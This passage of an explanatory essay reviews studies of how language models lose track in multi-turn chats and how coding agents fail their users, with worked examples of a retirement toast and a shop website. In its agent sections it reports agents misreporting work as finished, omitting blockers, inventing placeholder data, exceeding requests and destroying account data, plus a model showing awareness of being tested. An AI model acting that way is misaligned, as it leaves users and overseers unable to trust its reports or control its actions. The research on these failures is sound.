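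### Whether the information was missing

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that people express themselves in individual ways, while a model reads every message as an average user would mean it. For instance, the model might take a user's next detail as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. The researchers therefore dispute the idea that models are simply unreliable in conversation.

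They divide a model's performance into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

*P(R | C) = Σ over I of P(R | I) × P(I | C)*.

Here *R* is the response, *C* is the conversation so far, and *I* is one possible reading of what the user wants. *P(I | C)* is the chance that the model settles on that reading, and *P(R | I)* is the chance that it then gives that response. Suppose a model understands a request for a toast only 60% of the time, and writes a good one 95% of the time when it does. If a misread request never produces a good toast, the model will succeed 57% of the time (0.60 × 0.95), and better writing can raise that to 60% at most.

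Liu and colleagues then argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem. If the user has left something out of the conversation, a larger model only gets better at guessing what most people want.

Training can't tell a model a fact the user never mentions, such as that Taylor is dreading retirement. But missing information can't explain Laban and colleagues' results, because their simulated user had revealed everything by the last message of a failed conversation. The models failed to put the pieces together, since they reached nearly full performance when given the same pieces in a single list.

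The formula also assumes that once the model has understood the request correctly, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect its answer. Tack and colleagues found some evidence against this. Even when they gave GPT 5.5 an exact statement of the current request at every turn, it did somewhat worse on database queries than when it got the whole request in one message.

Liu and colleagues support their argument about scale with a "degradation" of about 60% that they say is nearly constant across models. The figure comes from Laban and colleagues' results, where it is the share of performance that models *kept*, and the loss was about 39%. The share kept was also not very constant, ranging from 50.5% for OLMo 2 to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout.

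Their remedy is more successful than their theory. It adds a *mediator*, another language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request instead of the conversation. To guide the mediator, the team took five failed conversations per task, paired each with the complete instruction, and had a language model derive general rules from the pairs. One rule was to collect facts only from the user's messages, not the assistant's replies. The table gives average scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

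| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The 91.1 for GPT-5.2 is the average of its four published scores, used here because the printed average of 92.7 doesn't match them. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7, and a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

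The mediator succeeded with only the conversation and a few general rules, which is further evidence that the missing information was already in the conversation. Its success doesn't show that the system adapts to individuals, because every conversation came from the same kind of simulated user.

Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait until they had enough information before answering. They then trained each model to bring its word-by-word predictions after a split conversation closer to those it made when given the same pieces in one list. This recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on school arithmetic. Tack and colleagues trained a small model on changing requests and raised its score from 64% to 76% without hurting its performance on complete requests.

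These results contradict the claim that training can't close the gap. They are limited, though, because in Chen and colleagues' training conversations the user always withholds some information until the last message, which gives the model everything it was missing. A model that has learned to wait might annoy someone who wants a rough draft of a toast straight away.

### How far the simulated user resembles a person

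Laban and colleagues' simulated user never says that an answer is wrong. After a bad answer, it supplies the next detail, which the model may treat as a sign that the answer was acceptable. A real person would probably object to an answer like the one about Taylor's well-earned rest. In this respect, the simulation is harder for models than a real conversation.

In other respects it is easier, because the simulated user states the main aim in the first message, never gives a wrong fact and eventually tells the model everything. Real people forget details, misunderstand terms and give up. Laban and colleagues therefore believe they underestimated the problem. They may be right, but they also cite a study in which people reproducing a complete instruction through a chat gave all of it 34% of the time, and doing so would avoid the problem.

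Many real follow-up messages also don't depend on everything that came before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that 36.4% of users' messages in real conversations can stand alone. Answers often stayed about as good when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier replies. Similarly, when Laban and colleagues had models translate a document given to them two sentences at a time, scores hardly changed, because new sentences don't alter the translation of the old ones.

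The drop is more likely when a new detail changes the whole answer. A toast is one example, since learning that Taylor dreads retirement affects the opening, the jokes and the ending. But Laban and colleagues didn't test creative writing, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a toast would go wrong.

Tack and colleagues' simulated user corrects itself with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that" and then gives the exact new value, but real users are rarely that precise.

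### Why people stop correcting

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from WildFeedback, a dataset built from 1.02 million real ChatGPT conversations. Only 38,992 of those conversations contained user feedback. The paper reports this as 3.89%, though 38,992 out of 1.02 million is 3.8%. Much of the feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

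Many conversations would have needed no correction, so the count doesn't show that users let 96% of misreadings pass. The figure also depends on what counts as feedback. Shaikh and colleagues included reworded requests as well as corrections, and found feedback far more often in the chats they studied.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out what holds people back when they use chat models. Eleven regularly used the models for complex work such as coding and research, mostly at technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, used them for general questions and other simple tasks. Ten of the 16 complained that the model lost track of the conversation.

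When a reply was wrong, many interviewees first repeated or reworded the request. One said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Some broke the task into smaller steps or added detail. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another model or did the work themselves. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and several hadn't known they could tell the model what was wrong.

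The team grouped these difficulties into four barriers, using Grice's maxims as a guide. In each case, the model's behaviour and the user's make each other worse.

| Barrier | What the model does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the original task | Abandons the conversation or starts a new one |
| Verifiability | Makes up facts or sources | Accepts the answer without checking it |
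| Communication | Apologises and repeats itself, or fails to ask what the user means | Struggles to explain what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves out things the user asked for, or changes things they didn't mention | Sends "try again" and little else |

Suppose the toast has the right story but sounds too much like a eulogy. A user who can't name that quality may write "make it better", and the model may respond by adding more praise. The user then has more to explain, and may conclude that explaining is pointless. The model could interrupt this by asking a clarifying question.

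Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program based on GPT-4o with extra tools for correcting the model. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, go back to an earlier point, or compare two versions side by side. They can also discuss vague dissatisfaction in a separate panel, where the model responds with clarifying questions, and get advice on a message before sending it.

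Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of feedback messages referred to the goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said what to change, compared with 66%. Messages to FeedbackGPT were more than twice as long. Clarity improved from 78% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants found it easier to give feedback in FeedbackGPT, but their ratings of the finished texts (3.91 out of 5, against 3.87 with ChatGPT) and of their own productivity were nearly the same. Nine of the 20 felt that they still had the burden of finding the right feedback. Highlighting a sentence shows where the toast goes wrong, but the user still has to work out why, and the model has to make use of the answer. With only 20 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in the texts.

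### Restating the request or starting afresh

A user can repeat all the details in the same conversation or put them all into a new one. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating them. In the *snowball* version, each message restates all the earlier details and adds one more. In the *recap* version, the user reveals the details one at a time, then restates them all in a final message. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

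| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating earlier ones (snowball) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again (recap) | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both kinds of repetition help, but starting a new conversation should help much more. When GPT-4o gets the details one at a time, about 41 of every 100 conversations fail, and a recap fixes about 17 of those. When it gets the same details as a list in a new conversation, only about 9 in 100 attempts fail. Even if all 9 were among the 41 that failed before, a new conversation would fix the other 32. The recap and the list contain the same information, so the old conversation itself seems to make the model perform worse.

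Repeating the request still helps newer models. In tests by Tack and colleagues where a simulated user switched tasks, restating the current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%. A general reminder to review the conversation helped less. The model scored 80% when given a single complete request.

Starting over in a new chat requires a complete list of requirements, which the experimenters had but a user may not. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new chat. They didn't test this, but Liu and colleagues' mediator does almost the same thing and recovered only about 60% of the loss. The user should therefore check the consolidated request before sending it, add anything missing and delete assumptions that came from the model. Asking for "everything I asked for, leaving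 out your own suggestions" is probably better than asking for a summary, because a plain summary helped little in Liu and colleagues' test.

Starting again also throws away whatever the model got right. When Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies, they spoiled about 15% of the conversations that had been going well, so a user whose draft needs only a shorter ending is better off asking for one. If the draft rests on a misreading, the user can copy any good passages into the new request. For Taylor's toast, the user might keep the paragraph about the flooded kitchen, leave out the golf jokes, and add that Taylor is dreading the last day and that the speech should last two minutes.

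## Handing longer work to an agent

In a chat about a toast, the user reads every draft, but someone who hands a day's work to an *agent*, a model that takes many steps such as searching and editing files, sees much less of it. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to build a new website and "move our customers over". The owner wants people to be able to log in with their old passwords and find their past orders, but the agent takes the phrase to mean the mailing list. It copies 3,200 names and email addresses, builds a page where everyone has to sign up again, leaves out the order history, and writes tests that check whether every name was copied. In the evening it truthfully reports that it has moved 3,200 customers and that all the tests pass.

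The agent has now built the database, the pages and the tests on one misread phrase. The tests can't expose the mistake, because the agent wrote them from the same reading. The owner could look through the files, but will probably start with the agent's report and may well read nothing else.

Programming offers the best evidence on how such work goes wrong, because some tools save the whole exchange between developer and agent alongside the code.

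### What counts as a failure in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. About 60% came from code editors such as Cursor, where the developer and the agent work in the same window. The rest came from command-line agents such as Claude Code, which developers tend to give broader tasks.

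The team looked for episodes of what they call misalignment, where the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intent and the developer visibly objected or corrected it. They didn't count cases where the developer fixed the code without comment.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote up candidate episodes with quotations. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and rejected almost half, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Over a third of the rejected claims were that an agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the visible log. Many others were criticisms of behaviour that the developer had never complained about. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2.

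GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode's form, cause, damage and resolution. Its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for form, but only 72% for cause and 64% for the severity of any damage. The experts initially agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases, so the figures on causes are much less certain than those on forms.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
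| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling for a developer who apparently wanted separate pages |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Announced that a feature was finished when it still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
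| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed an outdated build setup for errors in the project's own files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Changed the slides when the developer asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | Used a command format that the developer's system didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label.

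### Failures to understand and failures to obey

In one of the misread requests, a developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built a page that loads more memes as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. "Paginate" could have meant separate pages or continuous scrolling, and the agent chose scrolling without mentioning the alternative.

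Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to underspecified instructions like this one. A fuller request or a clarifying question might have prevented them. Other misreadings began with a clear message. The developer who asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape" wanted an explanation, but the agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer then had to explain that the whole presentation should be widescreen.

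Broken constraints are a different problem. The developer had already supplied the information, so more detail in the prompt wouldn't obviously have helped. Agents ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list or to wait for approval before marking a task as done. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

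Underspecified instructions account for only 15.36% of all episodes, so if the labels are roughly right, most of the recorded problems would have occurred even with complete requests. The 15.36% figure could be low, since the team couldn't determine the cause of another 26.85%. Developers are also more likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction than when it makes a small mistake they can fix themselves, which inflates the share of broken constraints.

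Little in the data explains why agents disobey. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to "instruction-following failure", but they use this label when an agent doesn't follow a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains it, so it mostly restates the problem. The experiments on long prompts described earlier suggest that the number of instructions may be one cause, since models met each requirement less often as requirements were added, and a long session accumulates many instructions. But it's impossible to tell from a log whether the model overlooked an instruction or gave it too little weight.

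It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has misunderstood a request or disobeyed it. In one of the worst episodes, a developer wanted customers to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the configuration, which replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer angrily reported that this had destroyed existing users' data. The agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again. The developer reverted the code, tried to recover the accounts by hand and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan a recovery. Few people would think to specify that existing accounts must be kept when asking for a change to how customers log in. Tang and colleagues classify the episode as a broken constraint, but they also write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was apparent.

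### When the agent's report is wrong

One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code and run checks, and that all ten items were complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error: the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The developer had asked for the check that should have found this error. Faulty code does more harm when the agent wrongly reports that it works, because the user then has a reason to stop checking. In the shop example, falsely telling the owner that "customers can log in with their old passwords" would be worse than not mentioning passwords, since the owner might believe it and launch the site.

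In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the result clearly showed it hadn't. An inaccurate report isn't necessarily dishonest, since an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from a test that covers too little. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate reports.

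A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the shop's agent can't open the old order database, so it builds the order history page with made-up orders and reports that the page is ready. An owner who reads only the report can't tell that the orders are made up.

OpenAI tests its models for this kind of omission and covers it in the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

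That improvement suggests that the models could often have mentioned the obstacle and that their instructions influenced whether they did. It doesn't show that a line typed by an ordinary user would work as well. The tests may also be an imperfect guide to daily use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, notes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore considers even an unchanged score a decline.

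### Little lasting damage, under supervision

In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the developer lost only effort and trust. In another 8.44%, the agent damaged the code or the system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. In ten of those, the damage went beyond the code and the immediate task, for example to cloud services or the project's saved history.

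These figures come from sessions in which users were watching the agent. They include only episodes that a developer noticed, and many developers objected before the mistake could spread. Someone who leaves an agent running and returns at the end of the day doesn't have that protection. Among episodes with system damage, 7.82% of those from command-line sessions affected something outside the project, compared with 1.60% of those from editors. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, which may explain the difference.

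The team could see a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes. Some of the rest may also have been resolved, because developers often move on without mentioning that a fix worked. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The last figure almost certainly understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode usually isn't counted if the agent fixes the error before the developer complains.

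### Fewer complaints, with a different mix

Episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, with a fitted trend of about ten fewer episodes per 100 user turns over a year. Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work made up a shrinking share.

Better agents probably explain some of the fall, but a change in the data may also have contributed. Command-line sessions, which became more common towards the end of the period, had about 5 episodes per 100 user turns, compared with 13 in editors. Tang and colleagues checked the trends in the *shares* separately for each setting, but report no such check for the overall rate.

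Their check supports the rise in broken constraints, which was statistically significant in both settings. The evidence on inaccurate reports is weaker, because the increase in their share was not significant in either setting on its own. Part of the overall increase may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports were already more common.

A rising share also doesn't mean that the problem became more frequent. If the number of episodes halves while the share involving broken constraints rises from 30% to 45%, a developer who used to see 30 broken constraints now sees about 22. Tang and colleagues suggest that training has improved code faster than following instructions or honest reporting because a test can check whether code runs, but the other two are harder to measure. This explanation is plausible, but the logs can't confirm it.

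The developers in this study all chose to publish their logs, so private company projects are mostly absent. The records also end in April 2026, before the release of today's leading models.

### How often developers step in

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) maintain *SWE-chat*, a growing collection of logs. Its first release, in April 2026, supplied over a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. By September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, again from developers who had agreed to share them. The following figures on interruptions, pushback and questions cover only sessions with Claude Code, about 69% of the collection.

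Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%, so developers pushed back about 15 times as often as it asked.

The pushback figure covers more than the agent's failures. It includes messages in which the developer changes direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", even if the agent had done exactly what the developer first asked. The small language model that sorted the messages also agreed with human judgements of what counted as pushback only 79% of the time. Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition and found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. A single episode can involve several complaints. The rate of real misunderstandings probably lies between the two figures.

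Inaccurate reports raise the same difficulty. Tang and colleagues' count comes to roughly one inaccurate report for every six sessions. Yet Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce in which agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Overselling seems narrower than inaccurate reporting, and the two teams studied different sets of sessions.

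Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of all the lines agents wrote survived into the developer's *commits*, the saved versions of a project. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agent itself replaced most of the rest. In 92 of the 100 deletions that the team checked by hand, the code had not reappeared in any form.

In the April release, only 44.3% of agents' code survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85%. Survival is also a poor measure of quality, because a developer who checks less will keep more. In sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the saved code, 65.0% of its lines survived, but an automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote.

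The collection contains few long stretches of unattended work. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, and 90% took less than a minute and a half. Only about one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer. Few people in these records tried leaving an agent alone until the evening, as the shop owner does.

### Replaying old sessions with newer agents

Recorded sessions can't show how a different agent would have done on the same job. Resending the developer's old messages to a new agent doesn't work either, because a message like "undo that commit" makes no sense if the new agent never made a commit. Researchers have built simulated users that are given the original developer's goals and respond to what the new agent does.

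Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 sessions into tasks of this kind. They had started with 11,260 but needed sessions with a clear goal, a recoverable starting point and a result they could check. Seven models attempted each task twice. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63% of its attempts and needed the equivalent of 1.38 corrections per attempt. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. (Each hint or sceptical question counted as a fifth of a correction.)

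Stronger agents thus needed less supervision, though even the best one needed more than one correction per task on average. The link between success and fewer corrections comes partly from the study's design, because the simulated user corrects the agent when the work goes wrong. People who compared real and simulated users picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated user could not interrupt an agent mid-turn, which real developers do.

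A later benchmark, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), suggests that the best agent depends on how detailed the user's opening request is. It replayed 58 sessions with five models and scored each model on the share of the user's goals it met, adjusted for the number of messages it needed. GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third when the request was detailed, and they swapped places when it was brief. With detailed requests, all the models met similar numbers of goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages. With brief requests, the Claude models met more goals.

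Each model attempted each task only once, and there were only 26 detailed and 32 brief requests, so the exact rankings could easily change. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who chooses an agent based on a benchmark with complete instructions and then sends it one-line requests.

The same team had 16 people each supply one of their own sessions, predict how three agents would rank, and then watch the agents replay part of the session. Afterwards, 14 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and 12 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. The replays lasted at most three turns, so a cheaper model might still have run into trouble later. Someone about to delegate a large job may learn more from trying two agents on a small piece of it than from a public ranking.

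### How much to delegate at once

The right amount of work to hand over depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how long it takes to check. Suppose the agent misreads something once every *m* minutes on average, each check takes the user *c* minutes, and all the work after a misreading is wasted. If the user checks every *L* minutes, a misreading wastes *L*/2 minutes of work on average, because it can happen at any point between two checks. For each minute that the agent works, checking and wasted work together cost

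*c/L + L/(2m)*,

which is lowest when

*L = √(2cm)*.

In an invented example, if an agent misreads the user once every five hours and each check takes ten minutes, the best interval between checks is about 77 minutes. If a better agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, the best interval only doubles, to about 155 minutes. A more reliable agent should therefore work longer between checks, but the interval should grow more slowly than its reliability.

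This calculation treats a wasted minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the user's. If the agent's time matters less, the agent can work longer between checks. The calculation also assumes that each check finds the mistake, which is doubtful if the user reads only the agent's report. And it doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting customer accounts.

Natural break points are better times to check an agent's work than intervals set by a timer. The shop owner could have the agent move ten customers first, then try to log in as one of them. That would reveal the misunderstanding before the agent built any pages that depend on it.

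### Which constraints to repeat

Long lists of instructions are harder to follow, so the user should repeat only the constraints that would cause serious problems if broken and those that go against what the agent usually does. Tang and colleagues describe agents that added checks for rare cases to scripts that developers had explicitly asked them to keep minimal. A developer who wants something unusual should say so again just before the relevant step.

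Past complaints are another good source. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Some projects are harder than others, so this doesn't prove that the same mistake recurs. But a developer who has corrected an agent twice for the same thing could put the correction in the project's standing instructions.

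The validation tests for SWE-WhatIf offer some support for this. Kim and colleagues identified actions that the original users had objected to, then told one agent to avoid them and another to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, or almost a third of the tasks where the two differed. The comparison overstates the benefit of the advice, because an ordinary agent wouldn't set out to repeat the mistakes.

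A written constraint isn't enough for serious risks, because many of the recorded failures happened despite clear instructions. The shop owner can write "don't change the live customer database", but it's safer to give the agent a copy and no access to the original.

### When to ask for a plan first

A plan is useful when a misreading would affect a lot of later work and the user could spot it in the plan. In the shop example, the owner wouldn't need to understand databases to object to a plan that included the line "Import names and email addresses; customers choose a new password when they sign up."

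Developers in SWE-chat already seem to use plans this way. Leaving planning mode accounts for only 0.1% of Claude Code's recorded actions, but was the last action before 14.7% of the interruptions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent just before it starts the work, when changing direction wastes little effort.

A plan can't help with a requirement that neither the user nor the agent has thought of. An agent that breaks explicit constraints may also depart from its plan, so the user should ask it to report any departures as it works. A user who wants only an explanation, as with the landscape slide, should say so in the request: "Explain why this happens, but don't change anything yet."

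The user can also decide in advance what the final report should contain. The shop owner could ask the agent to list everything it couldn't do, every place where it used made-up data, and every check it skipped. Nobody has measured how well this works when a user asks for it, but OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests it's worth trying. If the agent reports that it couldn't open the order database, the owner can give it access before any customer sees a page of invented orders.

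## Why it is hard to judge whether the result meets the goal

An honest final report can show the shop owner which parts of the new website are missing or made up. The owner still has to judge the rest, just as other users have to judge the toast, summary or program they receive. A result can be accurate, follow every instruction and still be useless, and people miss this for several reasons.

### Three questions about one toast

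Suppose the user sends the request for Taylor's toast, adds everything they remember about the night of the flood, and asks for two minutes. The model returns a two-minute toast that tells the kitchen story accurately and never mentions well-earned rest. But it tells the story from the user's side, describing the burst pipe, the ruined floor and the wet socks. Taylor doesn't appear until the second-last sentence, arriving with a mop, so the guests would hear mostly about the user's kitchen.

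The user has to judge whether the toast is correct, whether it follows the instructions, and whether it serves the goal of pleasing a room full of people celebrating Taylor. This toast is correct and follows the instructions, but it doesn't serve the goal.

The user can check the facts against their memory, and can reread the prompt to see whether the toast followed the instructions. To judge whether it serves the goal, they have to predict how it will go over at a party that hasn't happened yet. A toast can also fail the easier checks and still serve the goal. One that gets the year of the flood wrong, or runs to three minutes, might please the room more than a toast with neither fault.

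### No draft of one's own to compare with

Writing three bad openings for a toast teaches a person what a bad opening sounds like. A user who only typed a request lacks that experience and can tell only whether the speech sounds like a toast. Nearly every draft from a current model does, so this check doesn't show whether the speech meets the user's goal. The gulf of envisioning therefore also makes the output hard to judge.

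*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a study of 85 people, most of them students, who used a chat model to learn an academic concept and then to solve a logic puzzle. One group had an ordinary model that gave full answers. The other groups had versions designed to make them think, for example by prompting them to explain the idea to themselves or by giving hints.

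After the first task, the ordinary group rated its understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on the test. The group that had to explain the idea rated its understanding a little lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, the ordinary group scored 1.40 out of 4, and the group with hints scored about 45% higher. The score differences between the groups were statistically significant only on the puzzle.

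Everyone in the experiment used AI, so it can't show that a chat model makes people worse judges than they would be alone. The redesigned versions also gave shorter answers, which may have helped. Most of the published test statistics for self-rated understanding are identical to those for the scores, which looks like a copying error, so it isn't clear that the groups' self-ratings differed. Still, the people who read complete answers felt they understood nearly everything but lost over a third of the marks. A user in that position isn't well placed to judge a text on the same subject.

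### Criteria drift

Reading the output gives users a standard for judging it, but that standard keeps changing. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria through grading.

In one study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models checked what GPT-3.5 Turbo had done with 100 tweets. The model had been prompted to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs good or bad, and then selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Each person had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

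Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked outputs as bad if even one wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted the rule to say that *most* must be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether this broke the rule against hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

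Looking at outputs first helped, but participants still revised or doubted their criteria. Two people graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. Both kept refining their criteria afterwards. Another participant marked outputs as bad that they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. At the end, participants rated how well the automatic checks matched their grades, with scores from 1 to 6 out of 7. Those who gave low ratings did so mainly because they had been unsure of their own criteria while grading.

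Some of this drift is clearly learning, since nobody had decided what to do about "Nike" before seeing the output. The change from "every" to "most" is harder to interpret, because participants relaxed the rule after seeing that the model often broke it. The rule may have been too strict, or they may have been getting used to what the model produced. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, and compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work.

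The study had only nine participants with one session each, so it shows that drift happens but not how large it usually is. Participants also had 100 outputs to learn from. A user with a single retirement toast has much less evidence for correcting a bad adjustment, and may come to think that such a toast should be mostly about a kitchen.

### Asking for what one could not make

People often ask a model to do work they can't do themselves, and the same lack of skill makes the result hard to assess. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a developer survey in which less experienced programmers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing what agents wrote.

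The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain, and the benefit was concentrated among the seniors. The experiment measured drafting, not reviewing, but a junior who can't write the better clause without AI may well be unable to explain why it is better or notice when the AI's next clause is wrong.

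Before conversational AI, the quality of a text was a rough guide to its author's judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay typically reads like a novice's work, but with AI a novice can produce something that looks like an expert's. The novice also loses a warning sign, because a clumsy paragraph would have reminded them that they were out of their depth.

People can often judge things they couldn't make, because they experience the quality directly. A diner who can't cook knows when the soup is too salty, and a wedding guest who has never given a speech knows when one drags. A client can't judge a patent this way, because its weaknesses may not appear until someone challenges it in court years later.

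### Nothing on the page to notice

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is nothing on the page for a reader to doubt. Checking the citations wouldn't have revealed what was missing in the earlier case of tonsil surgery.

The clearest figures on omissions come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, in which 47% of the summaries left something out and 42% contained a hallucination.

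Counts like these depend on what reviewers notice. Lin and colleagues therefore built a system that points to possible omissions. They trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would use in a summary, using records of 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries clinicians wrote at the time. The notes for each stay averaged about 580 sentences. For a new summary, the system takes the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it and has a language model check which ones the summary doesn't cover.

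Two clinicians then reviewed up to ten of these candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 5.6 omissions per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with about 0.3 per summary in the earlier study (46 omissions in 147 summaries). The studies used different AI systems and hospitals, and the clinicians in the newer one also saw a short explanation of each candidate, which may have swayed them. Even so, the large gap suggests that people confirm many more omissions when someone shows them where to look.

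Software has a similar difficulty. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of the time were poor at spotting what someone had removed from a text, and did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by altering the source instead of searching the summary. They change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

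*Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)*.

*S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X′* the altered source, and *ℓ* the average log-probability of the summary's words. Altering the source should make the summary noticeably less likely if it mentions the fact, but should change its likelihood little if it leaves the fact out.

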